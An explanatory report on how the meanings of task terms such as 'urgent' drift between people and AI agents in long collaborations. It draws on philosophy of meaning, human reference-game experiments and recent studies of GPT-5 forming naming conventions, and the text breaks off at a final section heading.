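# How the meanings of task terms drift between people and AI agents in long collaborations

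## What it means for a task term to drift

A task term is a word or label that determines what someone does in a piece of work. For example, a support team answers "urgent" tickets first, an analyst removes "outliers" from a data set, and a programmer stops working on a feature once it is "done". AI agents now use task terms too. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running software and writing messages, and a person may work with the same agent for weeks or months. Over that time, the cases a term covers can change for the person, the agent or both, even as the word stays in daily use. The change can go unnoticed because the word itself looks the same.

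### One hundred tickets

Suppose a person and an agent sort support tickets for a software company. In January they separately review the same 100 tickets, and both mark the same 20 "urgent". They set the 100 tickets aside, unchanged, and work on live ones through the spring. In June they mark the old 100 again. The person marks the original 20 and 10 more. The agent marks only 16, all from the original 20.

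The extension of a term, for a given person or agent, is the set of cases to which that party applies it. Semantic drift is a change over time in a task term's extension that nobody decided on or announced. In January, "urgent" had the same extension for the person and the agent. By June, the person applies it to 10 more of the 100 tickets, and the agent to 4 fewer. The gap is the share of cases on which two parties apply the same term differently at one time. Here it is 14 in 100, and on all 14 tickets the person says "urgent" and the agent does not. The two agree on the other 86, but most of the 100 tickets were never borderline. Of the 30 tickets that the person now calls urgent, the agent leaves out nearly half.

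Drift is the change in one party's verdicts between two times, and the gap is the difference between the two parties' verdicts at one time. If the verdicts are yes-or-no and the parties start in full agreement, each ticket on which only one party has changed its verdict adds one to the gap. A ticket on which both have changed adds nothing, because they still agree. If the person has changed their verdict on *p* tickets and the agent on *a*, and *b* tickets appear in both counts, they disagree on *p* + *a* − 2*b* tickets. In the example, this is 10 + 4 − 0 = 14.

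If the agent and the person instead mark the same 30 tickets as urgent in June, both have changed their judgment of the same 10, so the gap between them is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. This is joint drift, in which both parties move away from the original meaning together. Comparing their labels doesn't reveal it, but someone outside the pair may still notice, such as a manager who hired enough staff to answer 20 urgent tickets in every hundred and now finds 30.

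*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) also treats meaning as a pattern of verdicts. It defines a term's meaning for an agent by the events on which the agent assents to the term, dissents from it or stays neutral. (The ticket example leaves neutral verdicts out.) It also separates outright contradiction from the milder case in which only one agent has a verdict. In the paper's illustration, one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The first agent means any case that raises a concern, but the second flags only severe ones, and both act as if they were enforcing the same policy. The paper's measure compares two agents with each other, so it would stay at zero if both drifted together.

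The people involved miss a gap because of their common ground, meaning what the parties to a conversation take themselves to know and accept together. In January the pair could rightly assume they agreed about "urgent", much like two people who have formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement on how to name a thing. By June the assumption is false, but neither side has had a reason to drop it. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, found something similar in a machine-learning research team they studied from February to June 2026. Members described times when everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but held subtly different views of priorities and success criteria, and they often didn't notice the differences until the next meeting. These differences were between people, and the evidence comes from a workshop, interviews and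 a survey. The study did not count verdicts on fixed cases, so it cannot show whether a meaning had changed or had differed all along.

### Where a change can come from

An agent's verdict on a ticket depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on the text the model receives. In a deployed model the weights normally stay fixed during a session, but the text changes constantly. The instructions, the conversation so far and any files the agent has opened must all fit into the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The full record of a job lasting several months does not fit, so agents keep stored notes, which are files they write in one session and read in another. Many systems also use compaction, which replaces the earlier working record with a shorter summary.

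If the same model classifies 4 tickets differently than it did in January, the cause is either the text it received or chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The provider may also have put a newer model behind the same name, in which case the weights differ too. We can say this without a view about what goes on inside the model. When Lindley and colleagues write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. Similarly, an agent's extension of "urgent" is the set of tickets it marks as urgent.

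People can undergo criteria drift, in which judging results changes their own standards. Researchers who code behaviour from recordings have an older term, observer drift, for coding that changes while the written scheme stays the same. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports that Cobb and colleagues found observer drift one week and four weeks after first coding athletes' behaviour, but that its own volleyball coding stayed almost constant over nine months. It is uncertain whether people would apply "urgent" as consistently, since a scheme for volleyball skills presumably leaves less to judgement.

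### Five things that look like drift

An announced redefinition also changes which cases a term covers, but it does so openly. For example, a person writes that failed payments now count as "urgent", and from then on both the person and the agent mark them that way.

A misunderstanding present from the start involves no change in meaning. For example, the agent may always have marked tickets whose senders used the word "urgent", while the person looked for customers who could not work. If every January ticket met both criteria or neither, the two agreed on all 100 despite the misunderstanding.

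Forgetting an instruction is not drift if the agent still applies the term to the same cases. For example, a person asks in January for a reply to every urgent ticket within an hour. By March that instruction has dropped out of the context window and replies take a day, but the agent still marks the same tickets as urgent. If the lost instruction had specified which tickets count as urgent, losing it could have changed the term's extension, which would be drift.

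A change of goal can also leave a label's meaning unchanged. The company decides to win back customers who have cancelled, so the person spends the morning on cancellations and turns to urgent tickets after lunch. The person and the agent would still pick out the same 20 tickets as urgent.

Random inconsistency is the hardest of the five to separate from drift. A person may mark a ticket urgent on Monday, not urgent on Thursday and urgent again the week after without having changed their standard. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts in each of four tasks, including spotting offensive language, and label the same texts again two weeks later. On average, the workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier labellers disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary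 tickets, but anyone claiming drift still has to rule out random inconsistency first. The direction and persistence of the changes help distinguish the two. Random changes would tend to remove some of the original 20 tickets from the person's urgent pile and add others, with different changes if the person marked the tickets again next week. If the person adds ten tickets, removes none, and marks the same ten urgent again next week, that looks like drift.

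The same study compares agreement between people with the stability of each person's labels over time. Joint drift would produce high agreement and low stability. Abercrombie and colleagues expected few items to show this pattern unless the values of a whole population shifted, and they put 9% of their items in this category. Their workers labelled independently of one another. Joint drift is easier to imagine between a person and an agent that takes corrections from that person, because the agent does not label independently.

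### Looser uses of the phrase

Researchers also use "semantic drift" for several other things, and figures for one do not apply to another. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) divides the decline of long-running agent systems into three types. In semantic drift, outputs depart from the original intent of the task; in coordination drift, agents stop working well together; and in behavioural drift, agents take up strategies nobody intended. Rath's example of semantic drift is a financial agent whose reports shift from the language of risk to the language of opportunity. This is a change of tone and emphasis, and the agent might still apply "high risk" to the same companies throughout.

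Rath reports that semantic drift affected nearly half of the agents by 600 interactions. All of the results come from 847 simulated workflows, and the simulation's parameters also determined what counted as correct. Rath mentions data from enterprise applications when discussing limitations, but describes only simulation in the methods. The figure therefore follows from a model's assumptions and does not estimate how often real agents drift. Rath's observation that this kind of drift needs no retraining is still useful, because it would mean that the drift comes from the accumulating context.

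Other authors measure drift with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) splits each agent's posts on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, into an early and a late half, and calls the distance between the two halves' average embeddings semantic drift. *SAHOO* (2026), on systems that improve themselves, uses the distance between a first response and a later one, scaled from 0 to 1. With the tickets, such measures could show drift in the term where there is none, or miss drift that has happened. If customers write about invoices in January and passwords in June, the embeddings of the agent's replies move far apart even though the meaning of "urgent" hasn't changed. And an agent that has stopped marking four tickets as urgent may still write nearly the same sentences as before.

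*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) uses "semantic drift" for the deviation of agents' colour words from the human colour words they first trained on. This is closer to a change of extension, though the measure covers a whole vocabulary and the agents work with one another rather than with people. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) uses "conceptual drift" for diverging meanings, goals and creative directions, so the term covers both the ticket example and the changed goal. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (2026), Yao uses "alignment drift" for a process in which past exchanges come to shape a system's output more than the user's current message does. Yao builds the account around an imagined scene and offers no measurements. This process might cause a term to drift, but it could also happen without any term changing its meaning.

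### Cases that no past use settles

So far the example has used a fixed set of 100 tickets. In live work, new tickets arrive, and some are unlike any the pair has seen. Suppose that in April the company's monitoring software files a ticket warning that a disk will fill up on Thursday and lock out 400 customers. Every earlier urgent ticket was about a problem that had already begun. The person marks this one urgent, but the agent does not.

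In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this situation open texture. A term has open texture if there could be a case for which neither its established use nor the facts of the case determine whether it applies. Waismann asked what we should say of a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts (*Open Texture and Analyticity*, 2019) point out that in some of these examples a presupposition of normal use has failed. People assume that cats stay roughly their usual size, just as the pair assumed that tickets report current problems.

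Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A sharper rule can cure or at least reduce vagueness. For example, a team that disagrees about "slow" can agree that a page is slow if it takes more than ten seconds to load. Open texture remains because no rule can settle every case that nobody has thought of. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. If the agent declined to mark the disk ticket because it lacked the forecast, more information would end the disagreement, whereas with open texture both sides still disagree when they have all the facts.

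Shapiro and Roberts write that speakers can decide such a case one way or the other, let the word take on two uses, or coin a new term, such as "urgent forecast". A decision made aloud is an announced redefinition, or close to one. Perhaps more often, the person just marks the ticket and moves on. That first verdict is not drift, because there was no earlier verdict for it to depart from. Drift begins if the new precedent leads the person to mark old tickets about nearly full disks as urgent when they counted as routine in January.

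Waismann doubted that there is always an answer to whether a word has changed in meaning. To ask this, he wrote in 1951, "is to operate with too blurred an expression". A definition by extension avoids part of the blur because it compares only verdicts on the same cases, so it doesn't cover a case that appears for the first time. This limitation is acceptable for most purposes. Shapiro and Roberts argue that communication needs a term to be clear only in the situations where people use it. In a collaboration that runs for months, though, the range of those situations keeps growing.

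### Agreement that fits more than one rule

Saul Kripke's 1982 version of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule raises a harder problem. Kripke's sceptic challenges the everyday view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that people meant something specific by their words in the past and that this determines how to use the words correctly now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates the argument with a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The right answer would then be 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, so their past use of "plus" cannot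 show which one they meant.

The ticket example also has a more ordinary version. Suppose that in January the 20 urgent tickets all came from customers who could not log in, and that all 20 customers had paid contracts. "Cannot log in" and "cannot log in and has a paid contract" then pick out the same 20 tickets. In April the company opens a free service, and one of its users gets locked out. The person has been going by the first rule and marks the ticket urgent, but the agent, whose verdicts fitted the second, does not. Neither has changed how they judge tickets. They agreed on all 100 tickets in January because none came from a locked-out customer without a paid contract.

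Writing the rule down doesn't fully answer the sceptic, who can ask the same question about the words of the rule, such as whether "cannot log in" covers someone who has forgotten a password. Another reply is that what a person meant in January depends on their dispositions, meaning how they would have answered then, including about cases that had not come up. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. He also objects that dispositions concern what someone would do, whereas meaning concerns what it would be correct to do. The first objection matters little to a pair sorting tickets, since they will only ever see finitely many. The second still applies, because comparing the extensions of "urgent" for the person and the agent shows how each applies the word but not who is right, and the person's 10 extra tickets in June may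 well be an improvement.

Still, the appeal to dispositions suggests how to classify a first disagreement on a new case. It is drift if at least one party would have given a different verdict in January, and a difference that was always there if both would have answered as they do now. For an agent, this can partly be tested. If the provider still offers the same model and someone has kept the January instructions and notes, they can give the April ticket to the agent in its January state several times. If it consistently answers "not urgent", as it does now, its verdict on this case has not changed, whereas a consistent "urgent" means that it has. If the answers vary from run to run, the January agent had no settled verdict on the case, which roughly fits the idea of open texture.

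We can't go back and ask a person in January, and if we ask them in June what they would have said then, they may well answer by their June standards. Having them judge the old 100 tickets again is a partial substitute, because their new answers can be compared with the recorded verdicts. But this can't show how they would have judged a free user or a disk that was about to fill.

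## How people settle on shared terms

In the ticket example, we assumed that the person and the agent agreed in January on what "urgent" meant. Most of what psychologists know about how two parties reach such an agreement comes from games in which pairs of people have to find words for things that have no established name.

### The repeated reference game

In a repeated reference game, two players have copies of the same pictures but cannot see each other's. One player, the director, describes the pictures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, picks out each picture from its description. Then they repeat this with the pictures in a new order.

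Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the game with eight pairs of Stanford students. An opaque screen separated the two students, and each had 12 cards showing tangrams, black figures built from seven simple shapes. The pairs went through the cards six times in about 25 minutes and could talk as much as they liked. After each round, the experimenters told them which cards were out of place. Overall, only 2% of the cards were misplaced.

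Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as looking like a person ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. This became "the person ice skating that has two arms" in the second round and "the ice skater" by the fourth.

Practice alone does not explain the shortening. Krauss and Weinheimer found in the 1960s that speakers shorten repeated descriptions less when they talk into a tape recorder than when a listener can answer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs add evidence from within each round. Descriptions got shorter towards the last card, as one would expect with fewer cards left to confuse it with. They shortened by 4.6 words per card in the first round but by only 0.4 in the sixth, so the number of remaining cards was not all that mattered. By the end, the pairs were relying on the names they had agreed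 on, however many cards remained.

### How a name gets accepted

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening as the result of partners proposing and accepting descriptions. A director who says "the ice skater" is proposing a way to see the figure, and the matcher can accept it by saying "okay" or letting the conversation move on. Otherwise the partners rework the description. In a repair, the speaker corrects it. In an expansion, either partner adds a detail, and they accept the longer description. In a replacement, the matcher rejects it and offers a different one. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left, the director agreed, and in the next round the director called it "the guy pointing to the left".

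The reworking soon became rare. The matcher simply accepted the director's name for a figure in 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the sixth. Directors also checked less often. In the first round, 35% of placements included a further exchange after the matcher had accepted, such as the director asking "You've got that one, right?", compared with 5% in the last round. Checking less made sense in a game with few errors and a result after every round. In a collaboration of several months, the same pattern would end most checks in the first weeks, before the term has had much time to change.

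Acceptance is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a matcher who carries on may have misunderstood without realising it, or may be pretending to understand. They argue that listeners are under pressure to accept, because objecting takes effort, may offend the speaker and may expose the listener's ignorance. In their view, partners aim only for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". For a pair sorting tickets, that might mean clearing the morning's queue. The pair can do this every day while disagreeing about a kind of ticket that comes up once a month.

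### Pacts and what happens when someone breaks them

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" in 1996, arguing that speakers consider more than which words will pick out an object at that moment. When a picture of a loafer lies among pictures of other shoes, "shoe" is too vague, so the partners settle on something like "loafer". Once the other shoes are gone, "shoe" would be enough, but Brennan and Clark found that speakers often kept using the more specific name. They were more likely to do so with the partner who had helped establish it than with a new one. The names also varied a great deal between pairs. In one study, people in two separate conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object.

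A pact can therefore outlast the reason for it, though not in all conditions. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) review this literature and note that when the goals of a task change, people switch to better-fitting names without explicitly renegotiating them. In these experiments, only the name changes, and the loafer is the same shoe throughout. They therefore measure how long people keep using a word, but don't test whether the word comes to cover different things.

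Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested what listeners do when a speaker abandons an agreed name. Each participant worked with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters, until both were calling an object by a name such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either that partner or a new speaker referred to the same object by the agreed name or a new one, such as "the silver pipe". Participants found the object equally fast with either speaker when they heard the agreed name, but they were slower to look at it when the new name came from their original partner than when it came from the new speaker. Metzing and Brennan infer that listeners expect a partner to keep using the agreed expression unless the partner means something different.

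This suggests that people are alert to changes in wording, which are the wrong signal for semantic drift. If an agent began calling its urgent tickets "critical", the person would probably wonder what had changed, even if the agent was still marking the same 20 tickets. But if the agent kept the word "urgent" and stopped applying it to four of those tickets, the wording would give the person no reason to wonder.

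### One word, two ways of seeing the maze

A name like "the ice skater" refers to a single card, so a misunderstanding shows up as soon as the matcher puts down the wrong one, but a task term covers many cases. The closest parallel to task terms in this literature comes from *Saying what you mean in dialogue* (1987), in which Garrod and Anderson recorded 29 pairs of Glasgow students playing 56 rounds of a computer game.

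The two players sat in separate rooms, each looking at a maze of small boxes joined by paths. Each saw only their own position and goal, and gates blocked some of the paths. To open a gate, a player had to get their partner to step onto a switch that appeared only on the player's own screen. The players therefore had to keep asking each other where they were and giving directions. This produced 1,396 descriptions of places in the maze.

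The descriptions fell into four types. In 37%, speakers gave a route ("go two along and two up"). In 23%, they used coordinates ("I'm at C 4"), and in another 23%, they named a line of boxes and a position on it ("third row two along"). In the remaining 17%, they picked out a shape, such as a rectangle, and said where they were within it. Partners came to favour the same type. Garrod and Anderson compared 20 pairs across two games, and both players favoured the same type in 10 of those pairs in the first game and 19 in the second. Fewer than a third of the pairs would have matched by chance.

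Different pairs used the same words differently. Some pairs used "row" only for horizontal lines of boxes, and others only for vertical ones. The players started from a convention, a link between word and meaning that holds across a whole community, and each pair then made its own local rule.

In one game, the meaning of "row" changed over a few turns, a very small-scale example of semantic drift. A player reported being in the "bottom row", meaning a horizontal line. The partner then used "row" twice for vertical lines, and the first player did not object and started calling vertical lines rows too. The pair then switched to plain coordinates and used them for the remaining 54 descriptions.

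Partners can also use the same expressions but interpret them by different rules. Garrod and Anderson give the example of a five-by-five grid, in which the middle box is "C 3" whichever corner a player counts from. Suppose both players letter the columns from the left, but one numbers the rows from the top and the other from the bottom. They will agree on the labels of the 5 boxes in the middle row but not on those of the other 20. If they count from opposite corners, they will agree only on the middle box. In either case, every label from A 1 to E 5 makes sense to both players, so nothing either says will sound wrong to the other. Garrod and Anderson observe that as long as people can interpret a partner's words by their own scheme, they assume the partner uses the same one.

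Partners agree on words when they use the same expression, and on meaning when they apply their expressions to the same cases. They can have either kind of agreement without the other. One pair in the tangram game never found a common way to see one of the figures, so the director called it "your monk and my machine-gun", but they still put down the same card. Conversely, players who count from different corners use the same words but end up in different boxes.

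Players in the maze game did not reliably keep to a way of describing the maze, even when they had just agreed on it. Garrod and Anderson found explicit discussion of a scheme in 15 games. In nine of these, the discussion came only after the pair had finished a whole game, and in the rest it came after an average of seven descriptions. The agreed scheme matched only 59% of the pair's later descriptions in that game. The other 41% were not necessarily misunderstandings, since a player may switch from coordinates to a route and still be clear.

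Most players seemed to follow what Garrod and Anderson call output/input co-ordination instead of negotiating. They phrased their next description by the same rules they had needed to interpret their partner's last one. This takes little effort and usually works, but if both players follow it strictly, neither can introduce anything new. In some pairs, one player led and the other adapted. The leader could change the scheme at will or, in one pair, keep it by restating any description that departed from it.

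An agent that takes corrections from a person is usually the follower, which is one way joint drift can happen. An agent that restated the old scheme, as the conservative leader did, would make the change explicit.

### From discussed cases to new ones

Partners extend agreed terms to things they have not yet discussed. In another maze game, one player said that a box sticking out from the right side of the maze was "like a right indicator". The pair adopted the phrase, and soon they were talking about a top, a middle and a bottom right indicator.

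Ji and colleagues tested whether this happens more generally. If an agreed name works like a person's name, it belongs to one object and should not affect how partners describe others. If the partners have instead come to see things more alike, their descriptions of similar objects should also become more alike. The experiment had 151 pairs and took about 45 minutes. Each participant first described 20 tangrams alone. The pair then played a five-round reference game with 10 other tangrams. Five of these were the target once in every round, and the other five were the target only once in the whole game. Finally, the partners described the original 20 for each other, without feedback. The tangrams came in groups of three similar shapes, one for the game and two for the descriptions before and after it, so the researchers could compare how the two partners described shapes that resembled one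 they had discussed.

The partners' descriptions became only slightly more alike. Ji and colleagues compared embeddings of the descriptions on a scale where identical texts score 1, and the average similarity rose by 0.03. Some of the increase may not reflect a shared way of seeing. Participants wrote the first descriptions alone and the last ones for a partner, which could have made their style more uniform. In each game, one group was also three copies of the same shape, so reusing the name from the game for that group would count as extending the name.

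Comparing the two kinds of game tangram should help to rule out such causes, because a general change in style would affect both equally. The rise seems to have been larger for shapes that resembled the repeated tangrams, but the evidence is weak. The researchers report an estimate of 0.01 with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.00. The estimate lies outside the interval, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, perhaps only in its sign. They also report a Bayes factor of 15.5 in favour of a difference, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94, and call this strong evidence. Any difference would be harder to detect because pairs had also discussed the other five tangrams once.

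The more a new shape looked like the one the pair had discussed, the more similarly the partners described it, and this relationship was considerably stronger after the game than before. So people probably do extend names to new objects, but only slightly and mostly to very similar ones.

Many small extensions could still add up to a large change in what a task term means. Suppose a person and an agent have agreed that a ticket is urgent if the customer cannot log in. They then get a ticket from someone who can log in only on the fifth attempt, and both consider it similar enough to mark urgent. Later tickets come from a customer whose login takes two minutes and another whose reports take two minutes to load. Because each ticket resembles the one before it, the pair might end up marking slow reports urgent without ever deciding that they are. As with the nearly full disks, this becomes drift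 once the pair would mark urgent what they called routine in January. Ji and colleagues mention that word meanings have been extended in similar chains in the history of languages, and that children use "dog" for other animals. Their experiment covers only one step, from a discussed shape to a similar one, so it cannot show how long a chain would get.

The partners in the experiment also had similar eyesight and a common language, so they were likely to agree on which shapes looked alike. A person and an agent may judge the similarity of tickets differently. If each then applied "urgent" to new tickets that seemed similar to earlier urgent ones, as people do, they would come to use the word differently.

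### Do people track their partner or echo the last use?

Psychologists disagree about why partners keep using the same terms. Clark, Brennan and others hold that people track what they have established with each partner. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's (1992) version, every reference that the partners accept adds to their common ground, and speakers design the next reference to fit that common ground.

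Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a more automatic process in 2004, which they called interactive alignment. Hearing a word or a way of describing a situation primes listeners, making them more likely to use it next. Since each partner primes the other, the two converge without either having to work out what the other believes. In the maze study, Garrod and Anderson had already noted that players who match each other's last description do not need an explicit model of their audience.

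In a 2002 study by Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar, listeners learned names for objects with one speaker, and then a second speaker used the same names. If the listeners had tied the names to the first speaker, they should have hesitated, but they found the objects just as quickly. Metzing and Brennan got the same result for agreed names, and their evidence for partner-specific memory comes entirely from the slower responses when the original partner used a new name. The two findings are compatible, because a familiar word may help listeners regardless of who says it, while they also remember who agreed to it.

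The dispute then turned to timing. In *Two steps forward, one step back*, Brennan and Metzing (2004) answered Pickering and Garrod by arguing for partner-specific effects. *Partner specific adaptation in dialog* reanalyzes the experiment with the shiny cylinder and concludes that such effects need not come late in processing. The question is still open. According to *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension* (2025), the first eye-tracking studies suggested that listeners start from their own point of view and use common ground only to correct themselves, while later studies found effects of common ground from the earliest moments. If listeners use common ground mainly as a late correction, a person hurrying through a queue of tickets may skip that step.

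None of these experiments was about drift, but the two accounts lead to different expectations about it. If people track their partners, a person who sees the agent leave a locked-out customer unmarked in June could compare this with what the two of them agreed in January, and object. The person would notice a sudden change but might miss a slow one, because each verdict that passes without comment also joins the common ground and so changes what later verdicts are compared with. If priming mostly explains how people come to share terms, each party follows the other's latest use and has no separate record to consult. A change by either one would tend to spread to the other, and the person would notice a difference only when the agent's words no longer made sense as the person understood them.

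The accounts also differ on what happens when someone works with several partners. Suppose a person spends the morning with a sales team that calls any request from a large customer "urgent", and the afternoon sorting tickets with the agent. Priming predicts that some of the sales team's usage will carry over into the afternoon, while partner tracking predicts that the person will mostly keep the two meanings separate.

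### Short games with right answers

These experiments provide much less evidence about how terms change over time than about how they form. The tangram game took 25 minutes, the maze sessions about an hour and the 2025 experiment 45 minutes. Garrod and Anderson brought six players back after a month but gave them new partners, so these studies don't show whether a pair would have kept its terms after the break.

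The games also had right answers. A matcher who misunderstood "the ice skater" put down the wrong card and found out within minutes, and a maze player who went to the wrong box saw that the partner's gates had not moved. Even so, pairs sometimes used "row" with different meanings for several turns. An agent picking out urgent support tickets has no such answer to check against. If it leaves out a ticket that the person would have called urgent, the customer waits longer, and the person may never see the ticket.

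## Whether people and language models form shared terms

The tangram and maze games had people on both sides. Since 2024, researchers have run repeated reference games with language models that take both images and text. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) found that models of that time could follow a partner whose descriptions grew shorter but did not shorten their own, though some, such as GPT-4, did shorten them under heavy-handed instructions. Shaikh and colleagues reported the same year that language models respond as if common ground already exists instead of building it step by step. Newer models can do very well when paired with copies of themselves but still do badly with people.

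### Three kinds of pair

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs made up of two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, or one of each. Each pair had a grid of 10 tangrams and played 50 rounds by text, taking turns as director and matcher. After each choice, both players saw whether it was right. Each figure was the target once in every block of 10 rounds, so a pair described it five times. The 109 students in the final data did not know whether their partner was a person. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus the format for its answers.

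The researchers measured accuracy, message length and word overlap. To measure overlap, they compared a pair's description of a figure with the pair's description of the same figure one block earlier. They divided the number of distinct words that appeared in both descriptions by the number that appeared in at least one.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per message | Word overlap |
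|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout, about twice the human figure at the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The AI pairs began about as badly as the mixed pairs but reached 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth. The mixed pairs improved too but finished below where pairs of people had started.

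In pairs of people, 68% of descriptions of the figures used an analogy, such as "the ice skater". In GPT-5 pairs, only 5% did, and the rest mostly listed shapes and angles or combined the two approaches. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short analogy that GPT-5 did not adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other.

In most combinations, a director reused more of the pair's last description of a figure if the matcher had understood it. The exception was GPT-5 describing figures to a person, where the person's understanding made no detectable difference to how much of the description GPT-5 kept. A pact can hardly form that way, because a description becomes an agreed name when the matcher accepts it.

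### Making the model sound human

Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the mixed pairs failed only because GPT-5 wrote too much and in the wrong style. They gave GPT-5 a new prompt (its standing instructions), telling it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 mixed pairs with this prompt, 39 with the original prompt and 32 pairs of people.

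The new prompt made messages in mixed pairs as short as those between people, with a similar share of analogies. GPT-5 also kept more of a description that had worked. Of the people who played with it, 59% thought their partner was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt and 84% of those who had a human partner. But accuracy improved only slightly, and the small rise in word overlap may have been due to chance. Mixed pairs still scored clearly below pairs of people on both measures.

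This rules out message length as the main cause of the failure and makes style in general a less likely cause. Inability to use short names isn't the cause either, because two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt combined short messages with very high accuracy. The researchers had used games between copies to develop the prompt, however, so this is not an independent test. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two people interpret them similarly, as do two copies of one model. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

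### Pairs that never met

Word overlap is weak evidence of a pact, because two speakers who describe the same figure will share some words even if they have never spoken to each other. Evidence of a pact has to show that the overlap depends on the speakers' shared history. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by comparing real pairs with artificial ones.

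Wang and colleagues took their human data from the KTH Tangrams corpus, which contains 42 spoken games with 3,288 rounds in total. Two players see the same board of 20 coloured pieces. One describes a highlighted piece, the other guesses, and they swap roles after a correct guess. Wang and colleagues adapted the game for 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, which played 905 rounds in total. Each agent had the full history of messages and boards from its game.

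To make the artificial pairs, the researchers matched a round from one game with a round from another that concerned the same figure at about the same stage. Where possible, the two rounds also had the same outcome and a similar number of turns. The researchers then analysed both rounds as if they belonged to one conversation. Both speakers had described the figure before, but never to each other. If overlap comes from shared history, it should be lower in these pairs.

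In real conversations between people, about one turn in five contained wording that both partners used. The odds of such a turn were nearly seven times as high as in artificial pairs, which combined partners who had never played together. GPT-5 agents shared wording about as often in artificial pairs as in real ones, with averages of 98.2% and 97.9% of turns.

Near the end of a session, the people also used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90% as many. The agents guessed correctly in 95% of rounds overall, but they made errors more often later in the game, when the pair had the most history to draw on.

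The comparison has three weaknesses. An agent's turn was about eight times as long as a person's, so almost any turn would contain some common wording, and at 98% there was almost no room for real pairs to score higher. The agents' artificial pairs also matched exact pieces, including colour, whereas the human ones matched only outlines, which gave the agents more reason to use the same words. Finally, a session stopped as soon as an agent gave away a piece's label, so agent pairs referred to each piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, and had little chance to settle on a name. When the researchers instead counted how much common wording each pair produced over time, the real agent pairs produced slightly more than the artificial ones in the middle rounds. Shared history therefore seems to have contributed a little to the agents' wording, but most of the overlap had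 another source.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Jones and colleagues conclude that copies of GPT-5 form conventions with each other, while Wang and colleagues conclude that the copies succeed without forming pacts. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Jones and colleagues use "convention" to mean names that one pair has developed, which this report calls pacts.

The two teams also made different comparisons. Jones and colleagues compared each pair's wording with its own wording one block earlier, so a pair scores high if it repeats itself, whether or not another pair would have used the same words. Their overlap scores therefore can't distinguish a pact on wording from the model's usual way of describing a figure.

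The AI pairs' accuracy is harder to explain by a common vocabulary. If that had been enough, they would have done well from the first block, but they began at 56%. Something in the earlier rounds helped them reach 99%, though it need not have been specific to the partner. After each round, both players saw which figure the description had been for. When a similar description came up again, the matcher could find the earlier one in its context and pick the same figure. If GPT-5 describes a figure in much the same way in every game, all the pairs would have ended up with similar lists of descriptions and matching figures.

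Neither team exchanged partners after the last block, a test that would show which account is right. If accuracy fell back towards 56%, each pair had developed its own names, but if it stayed near 99%, the names would work for any copy of the model that had seen the figures.

For now, the two results are compatible. GPT-5 benefits from the history of a game, but the words it uses seem more characteristic of the model than of the pair. In this report's terms, that is closer to a convention among copies of one model than to a pact. In long work with a person, if the text that records their agreement about "urgent" drops out of the context window, the agent would probably return to the model's usual meaning.

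### Prompts, pictures and later models

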